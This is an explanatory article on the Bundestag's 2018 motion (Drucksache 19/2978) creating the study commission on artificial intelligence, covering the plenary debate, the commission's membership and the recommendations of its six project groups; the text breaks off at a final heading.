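# The Bundestag's 2018 Motion for a Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence

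## How the motion came about and was adopted, May to June 2018

Drucksache 19/2978 is the motion that set up a study commission on artificial intelligence (AI) in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament. A Drucksache is a numbered Bundestag document, and this one is number 2978 of the 19th electoral term (2017 to 2021). The parliamentary groups (Fraktionen) of the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU, the Social Democratic SPD, the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke signed the motion. The Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) and the right-wing AfD did not sign it but voted for it when the Bundestag adopted it on 28 June 2018. The commission was to have 19 MPs and 19 outside experts, with about two years to do its work.

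### Study commissions and Rule 56

A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary body in which MPs and outside experts examine a broad subject and recommend action, but it cannot make decisions itself. The Bundestag created this type of commission in 1969 to prepare decisions on difficult and wide-ranging matters, according to *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook.

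The legal basis for a study commission is Rule 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure, the *GO-BT*. The Bundestag may set up a commission, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand one, even if the majority objects. The motion has to state the commission's task. The parliamentary groups agree on the members, whom the President of the Bundestag then appoints. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its strength. Each group may also send one MP, or several if the Bundestag so resolves. Apart from these MPs, the commission should have no more than nine members. The rule uses the verb *soll* ("should"), so this limit is a guideline. The AI commission had 19 expert members, more than twice that number.

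Rule 56 also requires a commission to deliver its report early enough for the Bundestag to debate it before the electoral term ends. If the commission cannot finish in time, it must submit an interim report, and the Bundestag then decides whether the work should continue.

Several rulings by the committee responsible for the rules of procedure mattered for the AI commission. Expert members have the same legal standing inside a commission as the MPs (a 1999 ruling), and the procedure of ordinary committees applies wherever Rule 56 has no provision of its own. Any member may attach a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum) to the report. In 1994 the committee also insisted that study commissions should prepare existing knowledge for the Bundestag and are not research institutes. The most consequential ruling, from 2000, is that the Bundestag cannot refer bills to a study commission, so others would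 have to turn the AI commission's recommendations into law. At most, the commission can send an expert opinion to the committee in charge of a bill, and that committee need not follow it.

In 2018 the nearest precedent was the study commission "Internet und digitale Gesellschaft" (Internet and digital society), which had ended five years earlier. An earlier commission, on the future of the media and Germany's path into the information society, met 46 times between January 1996 and June 1998 and produced five interim reports and a final report. According to the Bundestag's handbook, the plenary sent the final report to the committees on 24 June 1998, two days after the commission's last meeting. The electoral term was almost over, which left parliament very little time to act on the report.

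### From the May decision to the June motion

On 7 and 8 May 2018, the executive boards of the governing coalition's two parliamentary groups, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, decided to propose the AI commission. The three-page text of their decision is available as *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018) from the CSU-Landesgruppe, the Bavarian MPs within the CDU/CSU group. The two groups planned to introduce a motion in June and have it adopted before the summer break, and they did both on schedule.

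The coalition groups titled the commission "Künstliche Intelligenz – gesellschaftliche Verantwortung und wirtschaftliche Potenziale" (Artificial intelligence: social responsibility and economic potential). Their text had a strong economic emphasis. They called AI the greatest technological driver of digitalisation at the time and wanted Germany to take over "innovation leadership" in it. They saw the central issues as how to deal with AI, whether it needed national, European or international rules, and how far human authority over decisions was indispensable. Eleven draft questions followed, on subjects including ethical principles, the world of work, data protection, research and the transfer of results into products. In the question on ethics, the groups also asked how the ethical aspect could lead to more value creation. In the first question, they called for a balanced debate that would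 still put the opportunities in the foreground.

By late June the motion had a longer title, which included "wirtschaftliche, soziale und ökologische Potenziale" (economic, social and ecological potential), and the FDP and Die Linke had joined as signatories. The additions to the title were a smaller change than they appear, since one of the draft questions in May had already concerned economic, social and sustainable progress. But the word "sustainable" had been the only reference to the environment in May, and by late June the environment was part of the commission's name.

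The Greens saw the wider title as partly their work. In the debate on the motion (Bundestag 2018, stenographic record), their MP Anna Christmann said her group would agree because good talks between the groups had produced a truly comprehensive mandate, covering social and ecological opportunities and risks as well as economic ones. Her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the coalition and the other groups for taking up green ideas. Neither said who had proposed which word, and no coalition speaker gave a different account. The Greens therefore probably pressed for the ecological part, though the evidence comes from the Greens themselves.

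The commission's old, short title remained in use alongside the new, longer one. In the week of the vote, CDU Oberberg's local party newsletter *Berlin Aktuell* (2018) still announced the commission under the short title. Three months later, the SPD-Fraktion's press release on the first meeting, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), used the long title at the top and the short one in its opening sentence.

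### The debate of 28 June 2018

The Bundestag debated the motion as item 5 of its 42nd sitting and set aside an hour for it. Fifteen MPs spoke, and none opposed the commission. They disagreed about its timing, openness and likely effect and, in one sour exchange, about the list of signatories.

Sören Bartol, who opened for the SPD, said many people were asking why parliament needed a study commission when France already had its own AI centre and the federal government would present the outlines of its AI strategy in three weeks. He answered that the country needed a society-wide debate about a disruptive technology. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP supported the motion but would have liked more groundwork, and he listed countries that already had national strategies, including Canada, Finland, Japan and South Korea.

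Martin Hebner of the AfD interrupted Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU several times and then put a formal question to her. He said that before entering the Bundestag he had worked at a large financial services company on a project that used AI to interpret customers' letters. The commission was to report by 2020, and he asked what was left to define when all this was already happening. "You are much too late," he called out a moment later. Schön replied that the job of politics was to set the conditions under which the country could use the technology's opportunities and combat its risks, not to tell individual companies how to organise their work. She added that Hebner's AfD colleague Uwe Kamann had just asked for exactly this, in what she called a thoroughly good speech. Kamann had welcomed the commission as a chance to look at AI as a whole.

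Schön's answer meets Hebner's point as he made it, because companies' existing use of a technology is no reason for parliament to leave the rules alone. It is less convincing on the awkward timing that Bartol had mentioned. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU told the chamber that the government would present its national strategy that autumn, when the commission would barely have begun. He considered this harmless, since the results could feed into the commission's work. Christmann warned that the commission must not become a fig leaf for putting off what the government had already announced, and said she had seen neither a concept nor a budget for the planned Franco-German AI centre. Schipanski assured her that work on the coalition's AI projects would continue in parallel.

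The chamber divided only over how open the commission should be. Christmann objected to closed meetings, arguing that people would accept a new technology only if they trusted it, and would trust it only if they were informed and involved. She also regretted that the mandate did not provide for citizens to take part, and hoped the commission would make up for this through online participation or public forums. Janecek pointed to France, where he said the mathematician and MP Cédric Villani had discussed AI with citizens at more than 200 local events. The AfD's Marc Jongen agreed with the Greens that at least the ethical discussions should be public. Schön had said earlier that the coalition also wanted a debate with the public, but no speaker from the CDU/CSU or SPD explained why the meetings should be closed. The closure applied to the public and the press, but a 1995 ruling in the Bundestag's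 rules of procedure allows MPs who do not belong to a study commission to sit in on its closed meetings as listeners.

Jongen also complained that nobody had asked the AfD whether it wished to sign the motion. He said there was talk in the corridors that Chancellor Angela Merkel had forbidden it. Schön called out that this was false, and Bartol called out that every group had received the text. Schipanski, who spoke next, said that all the groups had been asked, that he did not know why the AfD had declined, and that Jongen should ask again. The denial is more credible, because three coalition MPs contradicted Jongen on the spot and he himself presented the Merkel story as a rumour. But neither side produced a letter or a draft, and the Bundestag's record does not settle the matter.

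Petra Sitte of Die Linke was one of two speakers who worried about what would happen to the results. She hoped the commission would cover everything from the regulation of current technology to the question of who dominates whom, human or machine. But she feared that the public would note the findings with interest and that they would then "disappear into drawers" without influencing political action. She said this would be a great pity, given how much work lay ahead.

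Mario Mieruch, an MP who belonged to no group, said that experts who had served on the internet commission still complained that almost none of its proposals had led to concrete political decisions. He added that the Bundestag itself was only now getting wireless internet. Germany had gone out of the football World Cup the day before, and Mieruch warned the new commission against passing the ball back and forth in midfield fifty times without a shot at goal. His verdict on the internet commission deserves some caution, because he gave it in a few sentences of a short speech and named neither the experts nor the proposals. But nobody in the chamber defended the earlier commission's record, and his worry is consistent with the rules, which give a study commission no means of its own to put its recommendations into effect. René Röspel of the SPD, who later became spokesman for his party's MPs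 on the new commission, also expected its reach to be limited. He said that two years were very short and that it would probably not get round to the question of what standing society gives human beings in relation to AI.

### Two votes and two dates

The Bundestag voted first on an amendment by the Greens, Drucksache 19/3016. It would have made all meetings of the commission public, according to *Wenn Maschinen denken* (2 July 2018) in Das Parlament, the Bundestag's own weekly newspaper. Hans-Peter Friedrich, the Vice-President in the chair, named Die Linke, the Greens and the AfD as supporters. A heckler from the Greens added "and one from the FDP", and Friedrich confirmed it. The amendment failed. Friedrich did not name its opponents, but Das Parlament reported that the CDU/CSU and SPD voted it down. Neither Friedrich nor Das Parlament said how the remaining FDP members voted. A talk printed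 in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019) still described public meetings as disputed.

Friedrich then put the motion to the vote. All the groups voted in favour, with no votes against and no abstentions, and he declared it adopted. He took the vote by group, so there are no figures for individual members. The SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release that Bartol put out the same day, attributes the decision only to the motion's signatories, the CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Die Linke, although all the groups had voted for it.

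On the same day, the Bundestag set up a second study commission, on vocational training in the digital world of work. The Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), Drucksache 19/2979, is the next document in the series and comes from the same four groups.

Both motions are dated Tuesday, 26 June 2018, and the Bundestag adopted them on Thursday, 28 June. Later sources confuse the two dates. References to Drucksache 19/2978 should use 26 June, the date of the document. The Bundestag set up the commission by its vote on 28 June. An SPD-Fraktion headline of 27 September 2018 added to the confusion by announcing that the Bundestag was setting up the commission, when the commission was actually holding its first meeting that day.

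## What the motion asked for and who sat on the commission

### The mandate

Three texts together describe the commission's task fairly fully: the coalition groups' draft of May 2018, two passages that the Greens later quoted from Drucksache 19/2978, and the commission's description of its brief. Only the quoted passages are the motion's actual wording. The draft is the most detailed, but the parliamentary groups kept negotiating afterwards, so some of its questions may have changed by the end of June.

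Christmann, Gehring and colleagues quoted the two passages in March 2020 in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. This was a minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage), a set of written questions from MPs that the federal government must answer in writing. According to the first passage, the commission had to produce "concrete proposals for the political decision-makers". The coalition groups had used the same German words in the last paragraph of their May draft, so at least some of that draft survived the negotiations.

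According to the second passage, the commission was to use its findings to identify where the state needed to act at national, European and international level. In May the coalition groups had asked whether Germany needed rules at these three levels, and in what form. The June wording is broader, because state action can also include funding or infrastructure, and it assumes that some state action will be needed.

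The commission gave a shorter account of its task in the executive summary of its final report, dated 27 October 2020 (Bundestag, 2020). The members were to reach a common understanding of the technologies, investigate their present and future effects on different areas of society, and jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. The summary also gives the date of the motion as the date of the vote. The federal government gave the correct date in its answer to the Greens, published as a Bundestag document in April 2020.

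The May draft, which the CSU-Landesgruppe published, opened with a section on the starting position (*Ausgangslage*). The AI motion itself probably did too, since the companion motion on vocational training, the Bundestag's Drucksache 19/2979, opens that way. In the draft, the coalition groups described AI as a paradigm shift. They wrote that earlier software followed programmed procedures, whereas AI systems could learn and increasingly apply what they had learned to new situations. The draft described AI without defining it, and the commission later also deliberately refrained from a definition. It clarified the term instead and dealt mainly with learning systems.

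All the examples in this opening part were of benefits. AI could support doctors in diagnosis and treatment, make firefighting safer, ease the strain on cities through better traffic control and reduce accidents through autonomous driving. The groups mentioned "challenges" and risks but gave no comparable examples of them.

In one of the eleven questions, the groups asked which forms of AI already existed and who was working on them in Germany and abroad. Two questions concerned ethics and law. The groups asked whether there were areas of life in which using AI was ethically indefensible, and others in which it was ethically required. They also asked about the conflicts that might arise when AI could decide faster than a human, or supposedly more effectively and rationally. They wanted to know which values such decisions would be based on and how to ensure that the decisions were legal.

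The social questions were mostly about work. The groups asked what AI would mean for collective agreements and for co-determination, employees' right to a say in how their company is run. On data protection and IT security, they wanted concepts that would take account of both technical progress and individual privacy.

Economic policy took up the most space. Three questions covered public and private support for AI, the conditions under which Germany and the EU could lead the world in it, and the rapid transfer of research into products, especially by small and medium-sized companies. Another concerned the need for basic and applied research.

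The draft does not mention military uses of AI. The groups listed security among the fields in which AI was driving innovation, but their examples of greater safety were fire brigades and road traffic. The adopted motion does not seem to have settled whether the commission would cover military uses either. On a panel the day after the commission's first meeting, Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, asked Aljoscha Burchardt, one of the new expert members, whether the commission would discuss military research at all (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*). He replied that he could imagine it, but that the subject might also be dropped and he could not yet say. He thought one had to take some position on the threat.

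The draft also has no question about machines that surpass human beings in general. The groups came closest when they asked about faster decisions and about how far human authority over decisions was indispensable, but both points concern the use of AI in particular decisions. Petra Sitte raised the much larger question of who dominates whom in the June debate.

The commission was to deliver its report after the summer of 2020, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018). The magazine Digitale Welt (2018) also reported that proposals were due after the 2020 summer recess. This left the Bundestag about a year to use the results before the electoral term ended, far more than it had in 1998 with the report on the future of the media.

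The members still had to work out how their task related to the government's AI strategy. Stefan Heumann, whom the Greens had named as an expert, raised this in slides that are available on the website of the think tank interface. He asked whether the commission should follow the strategies that other countries had already published or stand out with new perspectives, and how it should position itself when the government was already leading on strategy. He also asked how to balance public debate against work on the substance.

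### Nineteen MPs and nineteen experts

The parliamentary groups named the 19 expert members (Sachverständige). The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a list from 12 June 2020, shows which group each of them belonged to.

| Parliamentary group | Expert members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek | 7 |
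| SPD | Sami Haddadin, Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller, Lothar Schröder | 4 |
| AfD | Boris Hollas, Knut Löschke | 2 |
| FDP | Aljoscha Burchardt, Andrea Martin | 2 |
| Die Linke | Florian Butollo, Katharina Zweig | 2 |
| Greens | Hannah Bast, Stefan Heumann | 2 |

The two governing groups thus named 11 of the 19 experts. The MPs' seats were probably split the same way, since there were also 19 of them and proportional allocation is the fallback under Rule 56. If so, the governing groups would have named 22 of the 38 members.

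The full list of MPs is harder to establish. The June 2020 list contains 39, about twice the number of seats, so many must have been substitutes. Some people are marked as deputy members, but this refers to their role in a project group (Projektgruppe), a subgroup for one field. The experts Bast, Butollo, Heumann and Zweig are also marked this way, and without them the commission would have had only 15 experts. Nadine Schön, who had defended the motion against Martin Hebner in June 2018, is missing from the list, yet she signed a dissenting opinion to the final report. Several other speakers from the June debate took part, including Mario Brandenburg, Anna Christmann, Dieter Janecek, Marc Jongen, René Röspel and Petra Sitte. Hans-Peter Friedrich, who had put the motion to the vote, also took part.

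Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired the commission, and each group also had a spokesperson (Obmann or Obfrau). Burchardt explained on the panel with Kurz and Ullrich that the spokespersons met first to set the rough direction, and the full commission met afterwards. The programme for the presentation of the commission's results on 28 September 2020, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists six MPs who summed up for their groups: Röspel (the SPD's spokesman), Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU), Peter Felser (AfD), Brandenburg (FDP), Sitte (Die Linke) and Christmann (Greens). The other five were probably their groups' spokespersons too, although the programme does not give them that title.

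### The experts' backgrounds

The SPD-Fraktion described the experts as coming from all areas of society, but Burchardt saw mainly technical experts like himself, along with people from civil society who worked on internet policy or theological questions. The June 2020 list partly supports his description. Nine of the 19 experts had the title of professor, and another five had a doctorate. But people in industry can also hold the title of professor, so it doesn't prove that someone had a full-time university post.

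Haddadin was a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich. Zweig was a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, where she and her team at the Algorithm Accountability Lab critically examined how people use algorithms, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). Burchardt was a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He told the panel that DFKI received no basic funding and had to earn its money from grants and industry contracts. Hollas was at HTW Dresden, a university of applied sciences, when he advised a Bundestag committee on AI in May 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024).

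Of the nine experts discussed here, four worked in research and five came from organisations that try to influence policy. Schröder sat on the federal executive board of the trade union ver.di. Müller came from D21, a network for the digital society, and Kuhlen, a lawyer, from D64, which calls itself a centre for digital progress. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion presented these three and Haddadin on 11 September 2018. Dehmel was on the management of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. She appears in that role on the title page of Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a presentation dated 28 September 2020, the day the commission presented its results. Heumann came from the think tank now called interface.

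Experts were not bound to the parliamentary group that named them. Kurz, a former expert member of a study commission herself, pointed out that the experts were formally independent. Burchardt said that the FDP had proposed him but that he belonged to no party and was answerable only to himself. Judging roughly by the dissenting opinions of October 2020, experts often sided with the group that had named them, but not always. According to the executive summary published by the Bundestag, six of the seven CDU/CSU experts joined eight of the group's MPs in a dissent on data policy, but Klüwer did not sign it. Butollo joined two MPs from Die Linke in a dissent on business and work, but Zweig did not. A missing signature may have had reasons other than disagreement.

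There is little sign of turnover among the experts. The SPD's four experts, along with Burchardt and Zweig, held seats in September 2018 and still appear on the June 2020 list.

### Members and guests

The German word *Sachverständiger* can be confusing because it refers both to a commission's expert members and to specialists invited to a single meeting. Norbert Pohlmann, a board member of the internet industry association eco, took part on 3 June 2019 "als Sachverständiger" (as an expert), according to eco's *Enquête Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). He was a guest, not one of the 19 expert members.

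Members and invited guests could speak at the same meeting. The agenda for the commission's 18th meeting, on 10 February 2020, covered bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms (Bundestag, 2020). Zweig was to give an introductory talk as a member, alongside guests from Bitkom, the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch and the federation of consumer organisations. Dehmel already had a seat, so Bitkom was represented twice. Only members could help decide what went into the report, so guests could influence it only by persuading them.

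### The first meeting, 27 September 2018

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag President Wolfgang Schäuble present. In a press release from the SPD parliamentary group that day, Röspel said that technology should benefit people and not the other way round. He expected the commission to identify the potential and risks of AI and to help Germany become able to act in the field.

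Parliament's television channel broadcast the public meeting. Burchardt told the panel with Kurz and Ullrich the next day that not much had happened because 38 people had to introduce themselves. He found them a colourful mixture, with MPs from business, law and theology. He understood the commission's task as learning about the subject together, agreeing on what they were talking about and easing some of the public's fears. He thought they should also look for opportunities and for "no-go areas", including foreign models that Germany did not want to follow.

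The members also discussed whether later meetings should be public, although the Bundestag had rejected the Greens' amendment three months earlier. The Greens still wanted every meeting open. Some of the other parties were divided, and Burchardt thought that nobody opposed openness in principle. He often agreed with the Greens but wanted some closed meetings. He argued that politicians sometimes had to show where they really stood, and that a scientist had to be able to speak without the boss watching on television. The coalition's speakers had not made this kind of practical argument in June. He also made a weaker comparison, saying that outsiders do not sit in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing either. Kurz doubted that the Bundestag could be compared with a company. Her objection is fair, since a parliament, unlike Coca-Cola, owes the public an account of its work. But it does not answer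 Burchardt's point about speaking freely, and his proposal to open one in every few meetings would have met part of the Greens' demand.

The commission had not yet decided how to divide its work. It could form subgroups by government department, by technology or by field of application, and the members planned to discuss the choice at a retreat on 14 and 15 October.

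## The work of the six project groups, September 2018 to September 2020

### How the commission divided its work

The commission organised its work by field of application. It formed six project groups and ran them in two rounds of three, the first from February to September 2019 and the second from October 2019 to July 2020. The full commission handled the questions that came up in every field itself, such as data, law and sustainability. It also evaluated the results of other bodies, including the Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government had appointed in 2018 to advise it on rules for data and algorithms.

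Each parliamentary group chaired one project group, as the Bundestag's list of June 2020 shows.

| Project group | Fields in its full title | Chair | Date of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the economy | Industry and production, finance, services, innovation | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | 18 December 2019 |
| AI and the state | Administration, security, infrastructure | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | 18 December 2019 |
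| AI and health | Care, sport | Anna Christmann (Greens) | 18 December 2019 |
| AI and work, education, research | (none added) | René Röspel (SPD) | 7 September 2020 |
| AI and mobility | Energy, logistics, environment | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | 7 September 2020 |
| AI and the media | Social media, opinion-forming, democracy | Joana Cotar (AfD) | 7 September 2020 |

The parliamentary groups shared the chairs equally, but the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the experts they had named held eight of the 13 seats in every project group, not counting deputy members. The government side therefore had a majority, at least on paper, even in project groups with an opposition chair.

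The published summaries gave only the majority's position. Members could add dissenting opinions to the final report but not to the summaries. A few disputes appear in the footnotes, but a summary that records no disagreement is still weak evidence that everyone agreed.

Schröder and Röspel, who compiled a trade unionists' guide to the final report, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The full commission had held only 18 meetings by February 2020, so the project groups almost certainly held most of the 94.

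### The first round: economy, state and health

The economy group examined how far AI had spread in industry, trade, finance and farming, and what start-ups, mid-sized companies and large corporations each needed. It found excellent basic research in Germany but little use of AI across the economy. In the Bundestag's published summary, the majority called for more targeted and well-funded state support, especially for start-ups, applied research, infrastructure and the transfer of results to mid-sized companies. It hoped this would encourage smaller companies to invest more of their own money.

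A minority, which the summary does not name, objected that AI as such did not deserve support and wanted the state to fund only the development and use of AI that serves the common good. The group also disagreed about whether AI systems are value-neutral, an "empty shell" that people can fill with any purpose. The two disputes are related, because someone who thinks the technology is neutral can support it broadly and regulate its uses later, while someone who thinks it already favours certain purposes has a reason to choose among projects from the start.

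The group divided differently on data protection. The summary describes obstacles to collecting and processing personal data as a problem for German and European AI. In a footnote, the SPD and the Greens rejected the view that protecting such data was a hindrance. The SPD thus sided with an opposition party against its coalition partner, so the coalition's eight seats were not always a united majority.

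One of the group's main proposals was to set up regulatory sandboxes, places such as a particular hospital or motorway where researchers could test AI under lighter rules. It also wanted a central body that could steer policy and issue instructions, and reliable data on the economic effects of AI. The group called for data because it had struggled to assess these effects itself. Members who expected higher productivity and members who feared greater inequality could both cite studies, but there was no generally accepted body of data with reliable forecasts. The group also could not clearly separate the effects of AI from those of digitalisation in general.

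In two smaller proposals on consumers and the environment, the group suggested an international classification for AI products, similar to the energy labels on electrical appliances, and a "Sustainable AI" brand. It thought the brand had great potential if someone could define concrete criteria for it, but the group had not defined any itself.

The project group on the state dealt with AI in public administration, security and infrastructure. Christmann and colleagues set out several of its recommendations in their interpellation of March 2020. The group wanted authorities to check the risk class of the AI systems they used and meet the corresponding transparency requirements. Authorities should also make sure that a system did not discriminate in practice, including when officials made decisions with its help. This is stricter than checking the software alone, because an official may follow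 a system's suggestion more readily for some people than for others. The group also wanted authorities to involve citizens when introducing AI, and to release anonymised data in machine-readable form without licence fees.

The health group examined which uses of AI could improve treatment and care, and what hindered them. Its examples included detecting cancer in medical images, recognising signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech and monitoring blood values in intensive care for early signs of sepsis. It saw outdated hospital IT as one of the main obstacles. According to the group's summary, published by the Bundestag, the association of German university hospitals put the shortfall in IT investment at 5 to 10 million euros a year for each hospital. The group took this estimate from a 2014 position paper, so it was already five years old.

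The most detailed of its ten recommendations concerned patients' data. The group wanted patients to be able to release their data for research voluntarily, decide how much to release and withdraw consent later. Decentralised trust centres would remove or replace identifying details, and researchers could then use the data through a national care register or a network of registers. The group also called on the federal government and the states to harmonise their data protection rules. The TMF, an association for networked medical research, welcomed the results and pressed for quick talks on a uniform practice across Germany (TMF 2019).

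Patients should also be able to refuse the use of AI, provided that their refusal does not cause disproportionate extra costs for the health system or disadvantages for other patients. This condition could weaken the right considerably over time, because if AI became the cheaper and normal way to make a diagnosis, a diagnosis without it would cost more. The group recorded no disagreement on this or any other point. Its summary does not mention sport, although the group's title included it.

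The three summaries are dated 18 December, but in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), a press release of 19 December, Röspel said that the commission had published them that day. The Bundestag debated them on 20 December. Bitkom (2019) demanded that the government start on the proposals "tomorrow" rather than wait until the commission had written down every clever idea. It singled out the proposals on health, though it was not fully independent on these, since its own Susanne Dehmel had sat in the health group.

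### The second round: work, mobility and media

The group on work, education and research had little practical experience to draw on. According to its summary, published by the Bundestag, only 6 percent of companies in Germany had used or implemented AI in 2020, while 22 percent were testing it or planning to. The group considered the existing uses too poorly studied to provide general advice for companies.

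The group was equally cautious about jobs. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, although many people had to change what they did. But the group pointed out that AI might affect mental work, which earlier machines had largely left alone. New jobs might then not make up for the lost ones, or workers might lose jobs in one field while employers in another could not find staff. The group left the question open, which was reasonable given how few studies there were. It recommended monitoring each sector together with trade unions, business associations and research institutes.

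Its recommendations on co-determination went further, calling for employees and their representatives to have a say from the moment a company defines the aims of an AI system, not only when it installs the finished product. The group reasoned that a single approval at the start would not be enough because learning systems keep changing. It also recommended that employees be able to demand training on their own initiative and that decisions about staff remain with humans. It proposed making computer science compulsory in schools.

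Sascha Stowasser of the Institute of Applied Industrial Engineering told the group in January 2020 that existing occupational safety law was sufficient for AI. He said only the more detailed technical rules needed updating, for example to cover data glasses and smartwatches. The group reported this as his assessment but did not adopt it.

Risk levels were more contentious. The Data Ethics Commission had proposed sorting algorithmic systems into levels by how critical they were, and the work group thought companies could use a similar model for guidance. It wanted the model to cover benefits for different groups in the company too, so that rules would take account of opportunities as well as risks. In a footnote, it recorded that such levels were disputed both within the group and in the full study commission, but did not say who objected or why. The proposal to count benefits looks like an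 attempt to accommodate members who feared that a scale of risks would make AI appear only dangerous. The dispute continued even though the state group had recommended risk classes in December 2019 and the full commission had discussed them in February 2020.

The work group complained that it had too little time for such a central and many-sided subject. It had only begun to discuss the future of social security, and suggested that another body take up the question after the commission finished.

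The mobility group asked how AI could help make transport environmentally friendly, affordable and accessible to everyone. It covered roads, railways, aviation and shipping, and set out its preliminary findings in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). The main theme was data sharing. A new provider would struggle to offer journeys that combine trains, buses and shared cars without data from the existing operators. Those operators may have legal or commercial reasons to withhold the data, and the group wanted regulation to resolve such conflicts. It also recommended more test sites and, in rural areas, moving driverless public transport from pilot projects into regular service.

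The group's most direct demand was that the state, as the main shareholder of Deutsche Bahn, oblige the company to introduce existing AI applications as soon as possible and to set milestones for future ones. On certification, the group preferred to start with the existing standards for systems without AI, so as not to slow development unnecessarily, and allowed for further standards if they proved necessary. It admitted that research had barely addressed how to verify and validate AI systems. This is in tension with its preference for existing standards, which may miss faults peculiar to learning systems.

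The group recorded no dissent and described its recommendations as joint. It praised GAIA-X, a Franco-German project for a European data infrastructure, as a good example of a European approach. Nine months earlier, the economy group had not felt able to reach a final judgement on the project.

The media group studied how AI was changing journalism, the distribution of news and the way people form political opinions. In its summary, published by the Bundestag, it recommended consistent labelling of texts written by AI. It described automated journalism as programs that inserted figures and names from weather data or sports results into ready-made passages. The group thought that algorithms would remain unable, for the time being, to do research, conduct interviews or write opinion pieces. Language models can now write freely on almost any subject, which makes this description out of date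 but strengthens the case for labelling.

To deal with deepfakes, convincing fake recordings of real people, the group proposed an independent institution to help journalists, police forces, companies and political institutions check media content. The group also wanted large platforms to open their data to researchers, journalists and regulators, and advised a binding limit on the personal data that campaigners may use to target political advertising.

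The group strongly advised against the routine use of AI upload filters without human control. It explained that software could already recognise copied films and music quite reliably, even in altered form, but could not determine whether a copy broke the law, since that may depend on a licence or on the context of its use. Filters for hate speech had a similar weakness with irony, parody and quotation.

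The experts the group consulted disagreed sharply about social bots, which are automated accounts that post comments and sometimes pass for people. The group considered it highly unlikely, from a technical point of view, that such a bot could sway a political debate by constantly posting automatically generated content. But it lacked the data to determine how great the threat was. This was one reason it demanded that platforms give researchers more access.

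### Public access and the pandemic

The commission held its first meeting in public, but it is harder to establish how many of the 94 meetings were public. People outside the commission relied on the published summaries to follow much of the work.

The commission invited citizens to take part online, as Christmann had hoped in the debate on the motion. Liquid Democracy, an association that develops tools for online participation, ran the project with the nexus Institute, a research organisation, from January to July 2020, according to Liquid Democracy's project page, *Enquete Commission AI*. Anyone could discuss possible uses of AI, its risks, and its relation to privacy and transparency. The nexus Institute's *Online participation and focus groups on the results of the enquete commission* describes a plan to let the public comment on the commission's results and to use focus groups to include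 people whom the online offer did not reach. The economy group also intended to collect ideas this way for ambitious "moonshot" projects that would benefit society.

The first round's summaries, on the economy, the state and health, were available before the online project began, so the public could respond to finished results. The second round's summaries, on work, mobility and the media, are dated 7 September 2020, after the online project had ended.

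At the event on 28 September 2020, people could ask about all six fields. The Bundestag planned a live broadcast of two and a half hours, with questions submitted through the participation website. Nine expert members were to speak in three half-hour panels before the parliamentary groups summed up. Neither the AfD nor the Greens had named any of the nine. The final report followed only a month later, so the event was better suited to explaining the results than to changing them.

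The pandemic broke out in the middle of the second round, and its effect on the content is clearest in the mobility group's work. The group added a note that some of its forecasts were no longer valid, particularly for aviation and the car industry but also for railways and local public transport. It did not yet have sound studies of how people would travel after the pandemic. It stood by its recommendations but said that their urgency had changed and that future studies should help to prioritise them. The project group on work complained about a lack of time but did not mention the pandemic when it did so.

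### The government's AI strategy

The federal government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, less than two months after the commission's first meeting and before any project group had started. The economy group accepted the strategy as a guide for the coming years and said the main challenge was to carry it out quickly and flexibly.

The government planned to spend 3 billion euros on AI by 2025. This was more than other European countries such as France and the United Kingdom intended to invest, but the group considered it little by international standards. It cited a comparison by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, according to which a single Chinese city, apparently Tianjin, planned to spend 12.8 billion euros and the company Alibaba up to 16 billion. The comparison is limited because the group did not give the periods for the Chinese figures and because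 all the figures are for planned rather than actual spending.

A year after the strategy, the Bundesregierung (2019), Germany's federal government, published figures on the state of AI in the country. The number of AI start-ups had risen by 62 percent in a year. In June 2019, an initiative at UnternehmerTUM, a centre for entrepreneurship in Munich, counted 214 that met its quality criteria, including 86 in Berlin and 57 in Munich. These figures show that the sector was growing, but not what AI contributed to the economy or whether the strategy had caused the growth. A month later, the economy group asked for measures of these effects when it recommended attaching indicators to the strategy's aims.

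### The Greens' questions and the government's answer

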